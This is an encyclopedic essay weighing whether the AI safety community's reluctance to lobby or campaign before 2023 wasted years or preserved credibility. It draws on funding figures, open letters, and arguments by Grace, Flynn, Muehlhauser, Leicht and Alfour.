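# Did early restraint on AI policy cost or save anything? The retrospective debate

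## What the AI safety community did and did not do before 2023

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, funders and nonprofits whose main worry is that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. Its members think engineers may build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, and then superintelligence, which far exceeds them. They doubt that anyone yet knows how to control such systems.

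For most of its history, the AI safety community did little to warn voters or lawmakers about the risks of advanced AI. This is usually called restraint, meaning the choice, for whatever reason, not to lobby, campaign or seek publicity about those risks. That changed in 2023, and members have argued ever since about whether they should have started sooner. Some say they wasted years when they faced little organized opposition. Others say staying quiet preserved their credibility and gave them time to learn the subject. A third group thinks the mistake was pushing too hard in 2023.

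### A small field, 2000 to 2014

Two organizations did most of the early work. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, under an earlier name and with the original aim of speeding up the development of AI. Its staff turned to the dangers, and to the technical problem of averting them, only some years later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005, with a much wider brief that took in human enhancement and every sort of global catastrophe. Its first years were lean. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, remembers three salaried researchers besides the director, who sometimes took on less relevant topics just to pay the bills. (Anders Sandberg spent years at the institute and warns that this history is not an unbiased one.)

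AI became FHI's main subject partly by accident. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence*, which came out in 2014 and reached the New York Times bestseller list. A sister institute at Cambridge University, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), had opened in 2012.

The AI safety field was very small in the mid-2010s. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did almost all the AI safety work in 2014, spending $1.75 million between them. Spending then roughly doubled each year, to $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, when more than 50 organizations had AI safety programmes. The paper forecast $10.5 million for 2017. These figures are rough. The industry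 portion assumes $300,000 per researcher, and the totals exclude people working on AI policy for near-term reasons.

### Letters, principles and the first governance groups

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit then about a year old, brought AI researchers, company founders, economists and lawyers to Puerto Rico for a long weekend. The programme in FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) ranges from the effect of AI on jobs to whether an "intelligence explosion", in which AI would rapidly improve itself, was science or fiction. The founders of the AI company DeepMind attended, as did Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Elon Musk. The organizers said they wanted people to speak candidly, so they kept the press out and barred participants from sharing one another's remarks without permission.

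The meeting's public product was an open letter. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported over 70 signatures on 11 January, and more than 8,000 people eventually signed. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* lists among the signatories Stephen Hawking, the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. The signatories recommended more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, and attached a document with examples, but they requested nothing from any government. The letter's modest demands surely explain some of the breadth of its support.

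The Future of Life Institute held a follow-up conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017, which produced 23 principles. Several go well beyond the 2015 letter. The *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) call on developers to cooperate "to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards", and on everyone to plan for catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to their expected impact. They also call for "strict safety and control measures" for AI that improves or copies itself, but do not specify who would impose those measures or under what law. The document has 5,720 signatures.

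That same year FHI started its Governance of AI Program under the political scientist Allan Dafoe. According to Sandberg, FHI reasoned that a technical solution to AI safety might not be enough, because someone would still have to make sure developers used it. The programme published a research agenda, grew into FHI's largest team and left Oxford in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Money was no longer the main obstacle. Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, but hiring limits at the university left much of the second grant unspent. Two think tanks followed in 2019, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London. Governments had also begun to publish reports on AI, a few of which mentioned the long-term risks.

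### ChatGPT and the events of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and AI became a subject of general conversation within weeks. Its *salience* rose, which is political scientists' term for how much attention voters, the press and politicians pay to an issue. The years before ChatGPT, when AI policy drew little attention and little organized lobbying, are the *low-salience window*.

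Two other windows come up often in this debate. A *policy window*, an idea from the political scientist John Kingdon, is a short period in which a problem, a proposal and political interest coincide, so that a law can pass. All three are needed, so a campaigner with public alarm but no draft bill may still get nothing. The *Overton window*, named after the policy analyst Joseph Overton, is the range of ideas that people can voice in politics without seeming absurd. An idea can stay within that range for decades without becoming law. Sandberg uses the term to describe how many of FHI's own subjects went from drawing "sneers of derision" to being respectable to discuss some years later.

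Three events in 2023 mark the change in the community's behaviour and in the reception it got.

The earliest was another open letter from the Future of Life Institute, dated 22 March. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories would not agree quickly, it said, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium". It also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research. The letter had just over 1,100 signatures when Fortune covered it on 29 March (Kahn, 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*), and the total later passed 31,000. It differed from the institute's 2015 letter, which had some of the same signers, mainly in demanding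 a halt, enforced by governments if necessary.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Unlike the pause letter, the statement proposed no policy. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most advanced systems. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that leaders from Meta did not sign.

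On 1 and 2 November, Britain hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The UK Government (2023) announced a declaration by the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, on the opportunities and risks of "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose systems. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament listed further results: an AI Safety Institute, which Britain called the world's first, to test advanced models, and an international report on the state of the science, led by Bengio.

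### Four levels of activity

Most of what the AI safety community did before 2023 fell between campaigning and doing nothing, though people who argue about those years often speak as if it had done one or the other. It helps to separate four levels.

| Level | What it means | Who was there before 2023 | Rough size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Saying nothing in public about a danger or a remedy | Much of the community, on the idea of slowing AI down | |
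| Research only | Publishing on the risks and on technical solutions, without advising governments | MIRI; the safety team at DeepMind | MIRI: 7 research fellows and $1.75 million in 2016. DeepMind: 3 to 4 full-time researchers at the end of 2016 |
| Quiet engagement | Advising officials, answering consultations and placing experts in government, without a public campaign | FHI and its governance programme; CSER; the think tanks of 2019 | FHI: about 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic |
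| Open advocacy | Pressing the public or lawmakers for particular policies | FLI, on autonomous weapons; hardly anyone on advanced AI | |

The placements in the table are approximate because organizations did several things at once. FHI was primarily a research institute, but the British parliament invited at least eight of its staff to present to it, Dafoe spoke to a subcommittee of the European Parliament, and several junior researchers took temporary posts in government. MIRI and FHI also did a good deal of outreach through talks and books. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes the movement's historical approach as an "inside game", which roughly fits the table's third row.

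FLI is the hardest to classify. It sought publicity from the start, so it never fully practised restraint, and its campaign against autonomous weapons was clearly advocacy. On advanced AI, however, its 2015 letter and 2017 principles set out research priorities and norms of conduct, and neither put a bill before a legislature. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) classes nine organizations as advocacy groups, and only three of them date from before 2023: FLI, The Future Society and the Center for AI Safety, which began only in 2022. The list doesn't record closures of non-technical groups and labels them by their current work, so it could miss an early campaign that failed and shut down.

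No organization of any size kept quiet about AI risk altogether, but there was a silence around one remedy, actively slowing AI down. Three weeks after ChatGPT's release, Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, wrote in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) that people worried about extinction had historically "dismissed and ignored" this option. She agreed with another writer that the topic had been under a "quasi-taboo", but cautioned that she saw only her own corner of the community and that things might be different in Washington.

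### Three reasons for holding back

"Restraint" covers at least three explanations, and the verdict on the strategy depends a good deal on which one is true.

Some of the restraint was deliberate. The Centre for Effective Altruism's 2017 article reports that there was little focused outreach because "all organisations are stepping carefully" for fear of framing the issue badly. It also suggests that someone might usefully fill the gap within a year or two, so at least one observer close to the field regarded the caution as temporary.

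Some people were also just not interested. Grace mostly complains that people answered "of course not" and then stopped thinking. But the objections she collected from colleagues include strategic ones, such as the fear of handing the lead to less careful countries or of losing friends inside the AI companies. Lack of interest and strategic caution are hard to tell apart, even for someone who was there at the time. Some people did take an interest. One contributor to the forum discussion *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* describes expecting a surge of public attention and moving from technical research to outreach during 2022, before ChatGPT. This work included a competition for short arguments about AI risk.

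The field also had very few people. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) collects earlier counts of people doing technical work: about 30 in 2017, about 50 in 2020, and between 100 and 200 in 2022. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives a higher count for 2022, with about 300 people in technical work. The counts differ in whom they include, and each is at best an informed guess. Even the higher 2022 count includes only about 100 full-time people worldwide in AI governance, policy and advocacy combined. According to the 2017 funding article, money for non-technical work was already lagging, probably because nobody had a clear idea of how to train people for it.

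If the leaders of these organizations held back because they expected a campaign to backfire, they made a prediction that can be judged. If they never seriously considered campaigning, they made no such prediction, and a good result would be luck. If they had nobody to send, responsibility shifts to earlier decisions about grants and hiring. Hiring a lobbyist in 2017 might have meant one fewer safety researcher, when there were about 30.

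### What exactly is in dispute

The *actors* are the community's own organizations and their funders, since they are the ones who could have chosen differently. AI companies, governments and researchers on fairness in AI also affect the result, but their choices are not evaluated here.

The years that matter most run from the publication of *Superintelligence* in 2014 to November 2022. Before 2014, two institutes with $1.75 million a year had few alternatives worth discussing. The surge of 2023 was a separate decision and should be judged separately. A person can consistently hold that the community was too quiet in 2018 and too loud in 2023.

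People most often talk past each other about the *alternative action*. "Doing more" might mean a public campaign for laws on advanced AI, private preparation of draft bills, trained spokespeople and legislative contacts for when a policy window opened, or the same quiet engagement with three times the staff. Someone who is sure that a public campaign in 2017 would have failed may still regret that nobody had a draft bill ready in 2023. For those who fault the surge, the alternative is a quieter spring of 2023, perhaps with the extinction statement but not the pause letter.

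The *outcome* must affect the risk itself. Restraint did harm if it prevented or delayed a safeguard, or if it left opponents stronger. It helped if it preserved trust, built expertise or avoided provoking opposition, and if that later helped produce a safeguard. Signatures, headlines and meetings with ministers are at best steps toward such an outcome. Either claim also needs a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened had the community acted differently, which the sequence of events alone cannot provide. For example, the Bletchley summit may have resulted from a decade of patient groundwork, or a bolder movement might have obtained the same meeting in 2019.

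## The case that restraint wasted the years before the lobbyists came

Most people who regret the AI safety community's restraint argue that it gave up advantages that were easier to gain early on than later, and that it hardly thought about the choice. They rarely claim that a campaign in 2017 would have produced a law. The best statement of the complaint about thoughtlessness is Grace's December 2022 essay on slowing down AI.

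### Grace's double standard

Grace's main objection was that people who feared extinction were more ambitious about technical work than about politics. They had worked for about fifteen years on designing a safe superintelligence, and they treated the difficulty as a reason to work harder. But when someone suggested persuading the world not to build the dangerous kind, they called it hopeless because it meant coordinating too many other people. Grace doubted that the political task was much harder than the technical one.

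She used "slowing down" to cover cutting general funding for AI, moving researchers to less risky projects, and halting particular kinds of system until someone could show they were safe. For example, laboratories might agree in advance on when to pause, or governments might restrict the supply of computer chips. She suspected that many colleagues dropped the subject quickly because they pictured terrorism or an impossible global treaty instead.

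Grace collected objections over many months of conversation, much of it before ChatGPT, so her list is a fairly good record of what people near her believed at the time. Her longest answer was to the arms race objection, the fear of handing the lead to less careful developers elsewhere.

Grace replied with a simple game. Two players each decide whether to build. A player who builds loses one unit, and a player who builds alone also takes ten units from the other. She then added a chance that, if either player builds, everything is destroyed and each player loses ten units. One player's expected payoffs are as follows.

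| | No chance of destruction | 50% chance | Certain destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this player builds | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| Only the rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |

Building is always the better choice when there is no chance of destruction, and never when destruction is certain. When the chance is 50%, each player does best by copying the other, so two players who expect each other to hold back can both do so.

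Grace made up the numbers. With her payoffs, whatever the rival does, building is the better choice if the chance of destruction is below 45% and the worse choice if it is above 90%. Extinction is surely worse than a loss of ten units. If the loss were a thousand units, the lower threshold would fall below 1%, and even fairly optimistic players would prefer that nobody build. The upper threshold would stay at 90%, because in this game a second builder adds no danger. So a player who is sure the rival will build anyway should still build in most cases. The disagreement therefore depends on whether the rival would stop too. The game can't settle that, and Grace claimed only that calling the situation a race doesn't settle it either.

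Another objection was that stopping a valuable technology would be radical and unheard of. Grace answered by listing technologies she guessed were valuable but that people had held back for safety or ethical reasons. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Early researchers on recombinant DNA organized their own moratorium and then agreed to prohibit certain experiments. Her list also includes nuclear power, gene drives, geoengineering and human cloning. Hardly any country pursues human cloning, though as far as she knew, countries had never explicitly agreed not to.

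These cases show that people do sometimes hold back a lucrative technology. They are weaker evidence about what advocates could have achieved on AI in 2017. Drug regulators already had the power to refuse a trial, and cloning repelled people without much explanation. No agency had similar power over AI research, so advocates would have had to get one created. The vaccine ban is also an odd source of encouragement, since it may have caused a great many deaths.

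Some colleagues worried that advocacy would alienate their friends in AI companies. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher whom Grace quotes, predicted that pushing for regulation would fail and would lead AI researchers to see safety people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever." Grace replied that many AI researchers were worried about AI too. The median respondent in surveys of the field gave a 5 to 10% chance of human extinction, so a call for caution might well be a favour to them. She accepted that companies might retaliate, but thought people should call that a risk of punishment and stop describing advocacy as a betrayal. She also thought that if the safety community couldn't risk a quarrel, people outside it could do the advocacy.

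Her other replies were shorter:

- To the objection that any delay would be too brief to matter, she answered that even one extra year gives researchers more time and gives politics a chance to change. Public opinion about Covid had shifted within weeks in February 2020.
- To the objection that ordinary people would never understand, she offered her own conversations with taxi drivers, a makeup artist and her therapist, who had mostly followed the argument without trouble. She called this a weak guess.
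- To the objection that regulators knew too little, she answered that ignorant rules slow things down perfectly well.

The reply about regulators works only for someone who wants AI development to slow down in general. An advocate who wants a particular safeguard, such as a test before release, needs officials who understand what they are testing for.

Grace thought some objections could go either way, including that fast progress now might make later progress smoother and that safety research might work best on more advanced systems. She knew of no decisive analysis of them. She was also unsure whether anyone should try to slow AI in the near term, though she leaned towards yes. Her essay is good evidence that part of the community skipped an analysis it should have done, but she did not estimate how much was lost as a result.

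*What mistakes has the AI safety movement made* (2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts, three of whom thought the movement had underestimated its chances of winning over the public and passing policy. By this account, most people in AI safety long considered governance a dead end and hoped to solve the technical problem themselves. One interviewee attributed this to a general mistrust of governments.

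### No plans ready in 2023

In mid-2023 Ras1513, a pseudonymous reader who had followed the online forum LessWrong for at least ten years, asked why public attention had caught the community so unprepared. Much of the community's discussion takes place there, and that spring members were still asking one another how to explain the danger to outsiders. Yet it seemed obvious, at least in retrospect, that public persuasion and politics would decide the outcome.

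Ras1513 imagined that a parallel effort between about 2010 and 2020 could have produced people with media training, explanations for every level of education, prepared answers to common objections, and paid policy staff with contacts in government. The post compares these to battle plans kept in the basement of the Pentagon. It also points to the Federalist Society, which began as a small group of conservative law students and became a powerful network in the American courts.

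This complaint is easier to defend than it first appears, because Ras1513's post explicitly excludes campaigning before the subject was "culturally relevant", and Ras1513 agreed that it made no sense to take qualified researchers off technical work. A community could have done all this preparation while keeping quiet in public.

Several people replied that the community had been too small to do it, but one researcher at an AI company wished that bigger demands had been ready. Another, who was writing an introductory book on AI safety, thought a large donor should have funded a modest version several years earlier, spending up to $1 million on five to ten accessible books about AI and other catastrophic risks. The field could have found that sum by 2018, when FHI couldn't spend all of its new grant, though good authors might have been harder to find.

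A later open letter, written during Donald Trump's second term, extends the complaint from a lack of preparation to a lack of campaigning. It addresses the AI safety community and effective altruists, whose movement tries to do as much good as possible and supplied much of AI safety's early money and talent. Its author argues that loud public advocacy for slowing down is a simple and effective way to reduce the risk, and that neither community had engaged in it. People who spoke up seemed to get a reputation as fringe or radical.

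The letter predicts that campaigners would be ridiculed but that the public would listen anyway. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, most Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. The letter's historical model is the Cold War, when scientists warned the public about nuclear weapons, a mass movement followed, and bitterly opposed governments agreed to limits.

Neither piece of evidence applies well to the years before ChatGPT. The survey was conducted after its release, and people warning about superintelligence in 2016 could point only to a program that played Go, not to anything like the Hiroshima bombing that campaigners against nuclear weapons could cite. The letter's author also attributes the shortage of AI experts in government to how recently AI became a public issue, which partly excuses the people the letter criticizes.

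### Avoiding talk of extinction

In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, Alfour (2026) makes the harsher charge that the community's policy groups had plenty of chances to warn lawmakers and chose to talk about something else. Gabriel Alfour devised the lobbying strategy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for binding rules on the most powerful AI.

Alfour thinks these groups were wrong to act as if lawmakers would be hard to persuade, which led them to worry about respectability and the Overton window. In his experience, persuasion is the easiest step, because politicians don't want to die either. It is harder to get their attention, inform them, and find something concrete for each of them to do. Most of the lawmakers he met had never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction.

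When he explained this to people in AI safety, they usually agreed and then proposed something different, typically technical work, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, or awareness campaigns that left out extinction. He concedes that each alternative was defensible, but says they all took the place of telling people about the danger. He blames fear of seeming extreme, friendships with staff at AI companies, and a taste for clever plans. He writes that the result was being "10 years too late in informing the public and the elites."

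Another insider, the head of the French AI safety think tank CeSIA, describes similar behaviour in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026). He reports that almost all the think tanks whose members discuss extinction freely in private are vague about it in public. About ten civil society organizations, most of which had signed a call for international limits on AI, drafted a joint submission to an international consultation that named no specific risk. They feared that an official who disliked one item would reject the whole submission. CeSIA declined to sign, but it had removed the page about risks from its own website to look more institutional, which its head now regrets.

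The same essay also reports that of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI, 15 mention superintelligence and one mentions "takeover". This is weaker evidence of self-censorship, because most of those organizations probably never worried about extinction.

Alfour's claim that nobody laid any groundwork is too strong. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade on nonprofits and grants meant to persuade elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. His better point is that this money bypassed the public and most legislators. His main evidence that a blunter approach works is that 112 British lawmakers have backed ControlAI's campaign. But his evidence dates from 2025 and 2026, so it doesn't show how lawmakers would have reacted in 2016, before they had a chatbot to try.

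In replies to readers, Alfour also makes a moral argument that needs no such evidence: a policy group that believes in extinction risk and hides the belief is being dishonest. Someone who agrees can condemn the silence whatever it achieved, but whether honesty in 2016 would have made anyone safer is a separate question.

### Five claimed losses

Critics describe five possible losses: access to officials, the chance to frame the issue first, draft laws, trained advocates, and allies. Each claim depends on different assumptions, so a reader can accept one and reject the others.

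**Access to officials.** In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* (2025), the policy writer Anton Leicht recalls that access was easy to get in 2023 because politicians knew how little they understood about AI. They welcomed experts who could explain it, and the experts could add their own policy advice. His main example is Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, whose meetings with safety advocates led to the AI Safety Institute and the Bletchley summit. By 2025 politicians believed they understood the subject, and briefing them had become much more like ordinary lobbying.

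The earlier years were a loss only if officials in 2017 also wanted the explanation. Leicht's easy access depended on high demand, much of which came with ChatGPT. The contacts would also have had to survive elections and job changes, and access would have to be harder to get now than it was then.

The evidence is mixed on whether first meetings with policymakers are now scarce. Senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, 84 of them with industry, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group cited by the head of CeSIA. But the head of CeSIA also estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. If that is right, many first meetings are still available.

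Leicht describes AI safety in 2023 as politically undefined, so advocates could present it to conservatives as national security and to liberals as a check on big technology companies. Two years later it had a reputation as Biden-era regulation, and Republicans were suspicious of a new pitch. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) argues more broadly that, by working behind the scenes, the AI safety community left a vacuum that industry lobbyists, populist politicians and radicalized individuals are now filling.

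An earlier start would have helped only if a first impression, formed when few people cared, could last after millions of people had tried an AI product for themselves. Leicht's own account gives some reason to doubt this, since the framings of 2023 lasted barely two years. Advocates starting in 2017 might not have made the first impression either, because researchers on fairness in AI were already describing a different set of harms.

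The pause letter of March 2023 listed demands but included no draft bill. The lack of a draft did harm only if it kept a law from passing, a legislator would have sponsored the bill, and a bill written in 2018 would still have suited the systems of 2023.

That last condition is hard to meet. Tech Policy Press' *The End of the Beginning for AI Policy* asks whether safety advocates could have better used the window that opened in 2022, and puts the problem of regulating future technologies first among the issues to examine. One member of the community recalled knowing of no policy between 2018 and 2021 that seemed likely to help. There may have been nothing useful to draft, or too few people may have tried.

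A finished proposal can also go unused for years. The CeSIA essay gives the example of screening orders for synthetic DNA so that nobody can buy the ingredients of a dangerous virus. Experts have long recommended screening, it costs relatively little, and the American government's AI plan mentions it, but the United States still doesn't require it.

Trained advocates may be the most plausible loss, because training them would have required the least foresight. Somebody who knows how to brief a committee or answer a hostile interviewer is useful whichever law turns out to matter. The shortage has also lasted. The head of CeSIA estimates that American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and sees no established route for training lobbyists.

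The loss is real if such skills take years to build and if the trainees would have stayed in the field even though they had little to campaign for during most of the decade. The community would also have needed suitable people. One commenter on *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made* thinks the community's early members were so bad at politics that they would probably have failed.

A group with money can reach a large audience quickly, but trust between lobbyists and legislators' staff is harder to build at short notice. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that ControlAI sponsored an episode of the popular YouTube series SciShow that drew 1.8 million views.

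**Allies.** Once a subject becomes a political fight, people choose sides and remember who opposed them. Leicht notes that anyone can now look up where an expert stood on SB 1047, a contested California bill on advanced AI, and dismiss the expert on that basis. Before 2022, no such record existed. A former member of FHI remembers colleagues discussing, around 2019, how to repair the growing split between AI safety and AI ethics researchers. They had specific ideas, such as visiting each other's conferences, but nobody had time to carry them out.

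Early friendships would have been worth having if those groups had not yet settled their positions and the friendships could survive a later disagreement over an actual bill. But trade unions, parents' groups or ethics researchers would have wanted help with their own causes in return. Transformer reports Leicht's fear that a movement that takes up everyone's concerns will eventually drop the one it exists to address, extinction. An alliance made on those terms in 2018 might have brought more votes in 2023 for laws that did little about extinction risk.

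## The case that restraint protected credibility and let expertise grow

People who defend the AI safety community's restraint usually make two arguments. The first is that nobody knew enough before 2023 to ask governments for the right things, so it made sense to learn first. The second is that premature demands would have damaged trust that the community needed later. Several of the people involved wrote down the first argument at the time, so it isn't just an excuse made up afterwards.

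### Flynn's advice in 2017

In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017), Carrick Flynn advised effective altruists on how to prepare for work on AI policy. He had recruited staff for FHI for over a year and was managing its AI strategy programme, though he wrote in a personal capacity. He reported a wide consensus, which he shared, that with a few exceptions, the community should not yet propose concrete policies.

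Flynn made only a few exceptions. He thought people could safely recommend that governments fund safety research, commit themselves to using AI for the common good, and avoid arms races. He tentatively added joint research projects between governments, located in neutral countries. Miles Brundage questioned this last idea in a comment on the draft, warning that big new projects might leak information and politicize the issue.

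On most other questions, Flynn did not know which policies to push for, such as whether governments should tighten or loosen intellectual property law for machine learning, or whether developers should be strictly liable for accidents. He had heard thoughtful people tentatively argue that drawing wide attention to the dangers of AI might be bad and that greater corporate concentration might be good. A wrong choice would also be hard to undo, because legislators are hard to persuade to pass the exact opposite of a law you recently lobbied for. Another reason for restraint was the fear that governments impressed by the power of advanced AI would race to build it, and Flynn thought an arms race much easier to start than to stop.

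In the meantime, Flynn wanted people to take influential jobs in government, global institutions and technology firms, so that they would be ready to mobilize quickly once researchers had worked out what to ask for. His list of useful careers included lobbying and party politics. He called the missing work "disentanglement research", which means turning huge, ill-defined questions into smaller ones that ordinary researchers can answer. He thought very few people were good at it.

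*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, which Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn began in 2016 and published in 2020, shows how far this work was from a draft bill. It asks how the prospect of superintelligence should change people's political priorities, whatever those priorities are now. The paper looks for a simple function that takes the emphasis someone currently gives to, say, economic equality and returns the emphasis that person should give it in the special circumstances superintelligence would bring about. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn called the method a "vector field" because it attaches a direction of change to every starting position, much as a weather map attaches an arrow to every place.

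Bostrom and colleagues concluded that if superintelligence made the world enormously rich, a tiny share of its resources could satisfy many modest goals, such as a basic income for everyone. It would then matter less how generous the people in control were on average than whether they were generous at all. A legislator in 2018 could not have done much with this conclusion, and Bostrom and colleagues acknowledged that concrete policy options needed further work.

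They also thought governments might have to act much faster during a transition to superintelligence than treaty negotiations normally allow. That counts against waiting, since a government in a hurry has more use for a proposal that is already drafted.

One of Flynn's readers, who claimed an inside view of Washington, raised other objections. The reader pointed out that China had just published a national AI strategy and that American think tanks were hiring. If safety people offered no recommendations, the reader argued, officials would take them from others, who would gain lasting influence. Officials who first heard about AI as a source of military advantage might keep thinking of it that way. The reader also thought it better to make reversible mistakes early, when they would do less harm.

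Another reader doubted that clever generalists could work out a strategy by theorizing. If ten of them tried to explain the medical establishment, the reader suggested, someone with years of experience in it could refute their explanations within minutes. The reader thought people would learn more by working with the relevant institutions, even on less important problems. Flynn's post now carries the label "No longer endorsed".

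### Four years later, still no agreement

Flynn expected research to clear the way for action. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), Luke Muehlhauser described what had happened since. He led AI governance grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, and was writing for longtermists, who give great weight to how present choices affect the distant future.

Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people in the field, who had "very little consensus on which intermediate goals are net-positive to pursue". They did not even agree on whether faster or slower AI progress would reduce the risk of extinction. He thought there might be less consensus than a few years earlier, perhaps only because more people had joined the discussion. Several people, including him, had tried to do research that would settle such questions,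 and he wasn't sure they had achieved much. He later told a reader that unpublished work of this kind had usually failed to persuade anyone who didn't already sympathize with its conclusions.

This affected what the field's money could buy. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* calls the problem "sign uncertainty", which means not knowing whether achieving a goal would do good or harm. This is worse than doubting whether a campaign will succeed, because a successful campaign might leave everyone less safe.

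Uncertainty about whether a law would help or harm can justify waiting, as an invented example shows. Suppose a law has a 60% chance of doing ten units of good and a 40% chance of doing ten units of harm. Passing it now would do 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 units of good on average. If researchers could first find out which it would do, advocates would push for the law only if it would help, and the average would rise to 0.6 × 10 = 6.

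But the research might fail, or the chance to pass the law might disappear first. Let *r* be the probability that research settles the question and *w* the probability that the law can still be passed afterwards. Waiting is then worth *w*(2 + 4*r*), so it beats acting now only if *w* is greater than 1/(1 + 2*r*). If research has a 50% chance of settling the question, waiting is better when *w* is above 50%. If research has only a 10% chance, *w* must be above about 83%.

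Muehlhauser's account suggests that *r* was low between 2017 and 2021, at least for the big strategic questions, which weakens the claim that restraint let expertise grow. But officials were keener to hear about AI risk in 2023 than they had been in 2017, so people who waited did not miss their only chance.

Some expertise also grew. Muehlhauser found recent work on the semiconductor supply chain especially informative, along with forecasts of when transformative AI might arrive. Officials benefit from knowing which few companies make the machines that produce advanced chips, whether they favor faster or slower AI progress.

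He advised individuals to build up credibility, "both deserved and perceived", over many years of service, so that they would be in a position to help during an "AI crunch time", when governments and companies would make the most important decisions. He guessed that if this period came before 2100, it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last 2 to 15 years. To someone who believed that, spending 2021 on a public campaign would have looked like a poor use of a career. But the same forecast gave people a reason to hurry, since 2025 was only four years away and it takes time to earn a reputation.

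### The defence in 2023

In mid-2023, Ras1513 asked why the community had been so unprepared, and several people who had lived through those years replied. One respondent wondered what the best communicators should have done differently. Rob Miles had run a YouTube channel on AI safety since 2017, and Kelsey Piper had written for Vox since 2018. Jason Matheny had co-chaired the task force that wrote the US government's 2016 strategic plan for AI, and then founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The respondent described the rest of the community as mostly computer scientists "with no particular talent at talking to people".

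The same respondent thought that any plan would have gone out of date every couple of years, because nobody knew which policies advocates would need to propose or which arguments they would have to answer. Later events partly support this. Leicht observes in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025) that a movement organized around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around rules for models trained with more than about 10²⁵ calculations, would have been basically unworkable by the time he wrote. If demands from 2023 became unworkable within two years, a bill from 2017 would surely have needed rewriting. Contacts and speaking skills last longer, though, so this is mainly an argument against drafting laws early.

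A former FHI researcher said the institute had too few people for the topics it covered. Toby Ord was writing *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk, and the researcher still considered this a better use of his time than preparing for a public debate. A project to test public messages about such risks made no progress for lack of staff. Dozens of topics each deserved their own organization, the researcher said, but each got about a fifth of one junior person's time.

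But the shortage of campaigners was partly the community's own doing. Other respondents remembered influential members resisting mass persuasion and sometimes discouraging people who wanted to try it. The 2022 competition for short arguments about AI risk caused a row on LessWrong because it looked too much like advocacy, and one respondent thought norms against advocacy had put campaigners off.

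The most optimistic respondent rejected the question. They pointed out that extinction risk had become a semi-respectable worry among leading researchers, that most big Western newspapers had published sympathetic articles, and that Britain was spending millions on safety. They thought this was "obviously" the result of twenty years of groundwork.

Some of the groundwork is easy to trace. Hinton and Bengio had signed the 2015 letter on AI research long before they signed the extinction statement, and Matheny, who once worked at FHI, had become head of RAND, a large American policy research institute. But the respondent's "obviously" is too strong, because ChatGPT arrived at the same time and would have alarmed many people anyway. Even if the respondent is right, the credit belongs to the books, letters and government jobs, so someone who wishes the community had done more before 2023 could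 cite the same successes.

### The collapse of FTX

The collapse of FTX, a large cryptocurrency exchange, severely tested the community's credibility just before ChatGPT appeared. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, later went to prison for fraud. He was probably the best-known effective altruist and had funded research on AI risk. FTX also owned a large stake in Anthropic.

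People in the 2023 discussion mostly thought that the general public had never connected the FTX scandal with AI safety. Journalists and officials who dealt with the field did know about the connection, and opponents brought it up when they could. One respondent judged that FTX had "seriously undermined the insider credibility" of the field's most powerful advocates, but had left them enough to work with. In 2025 Leicht still described the scandal as a "hard hit". These are impressions from people who work in or near AI policy, and none of them measured the loss.

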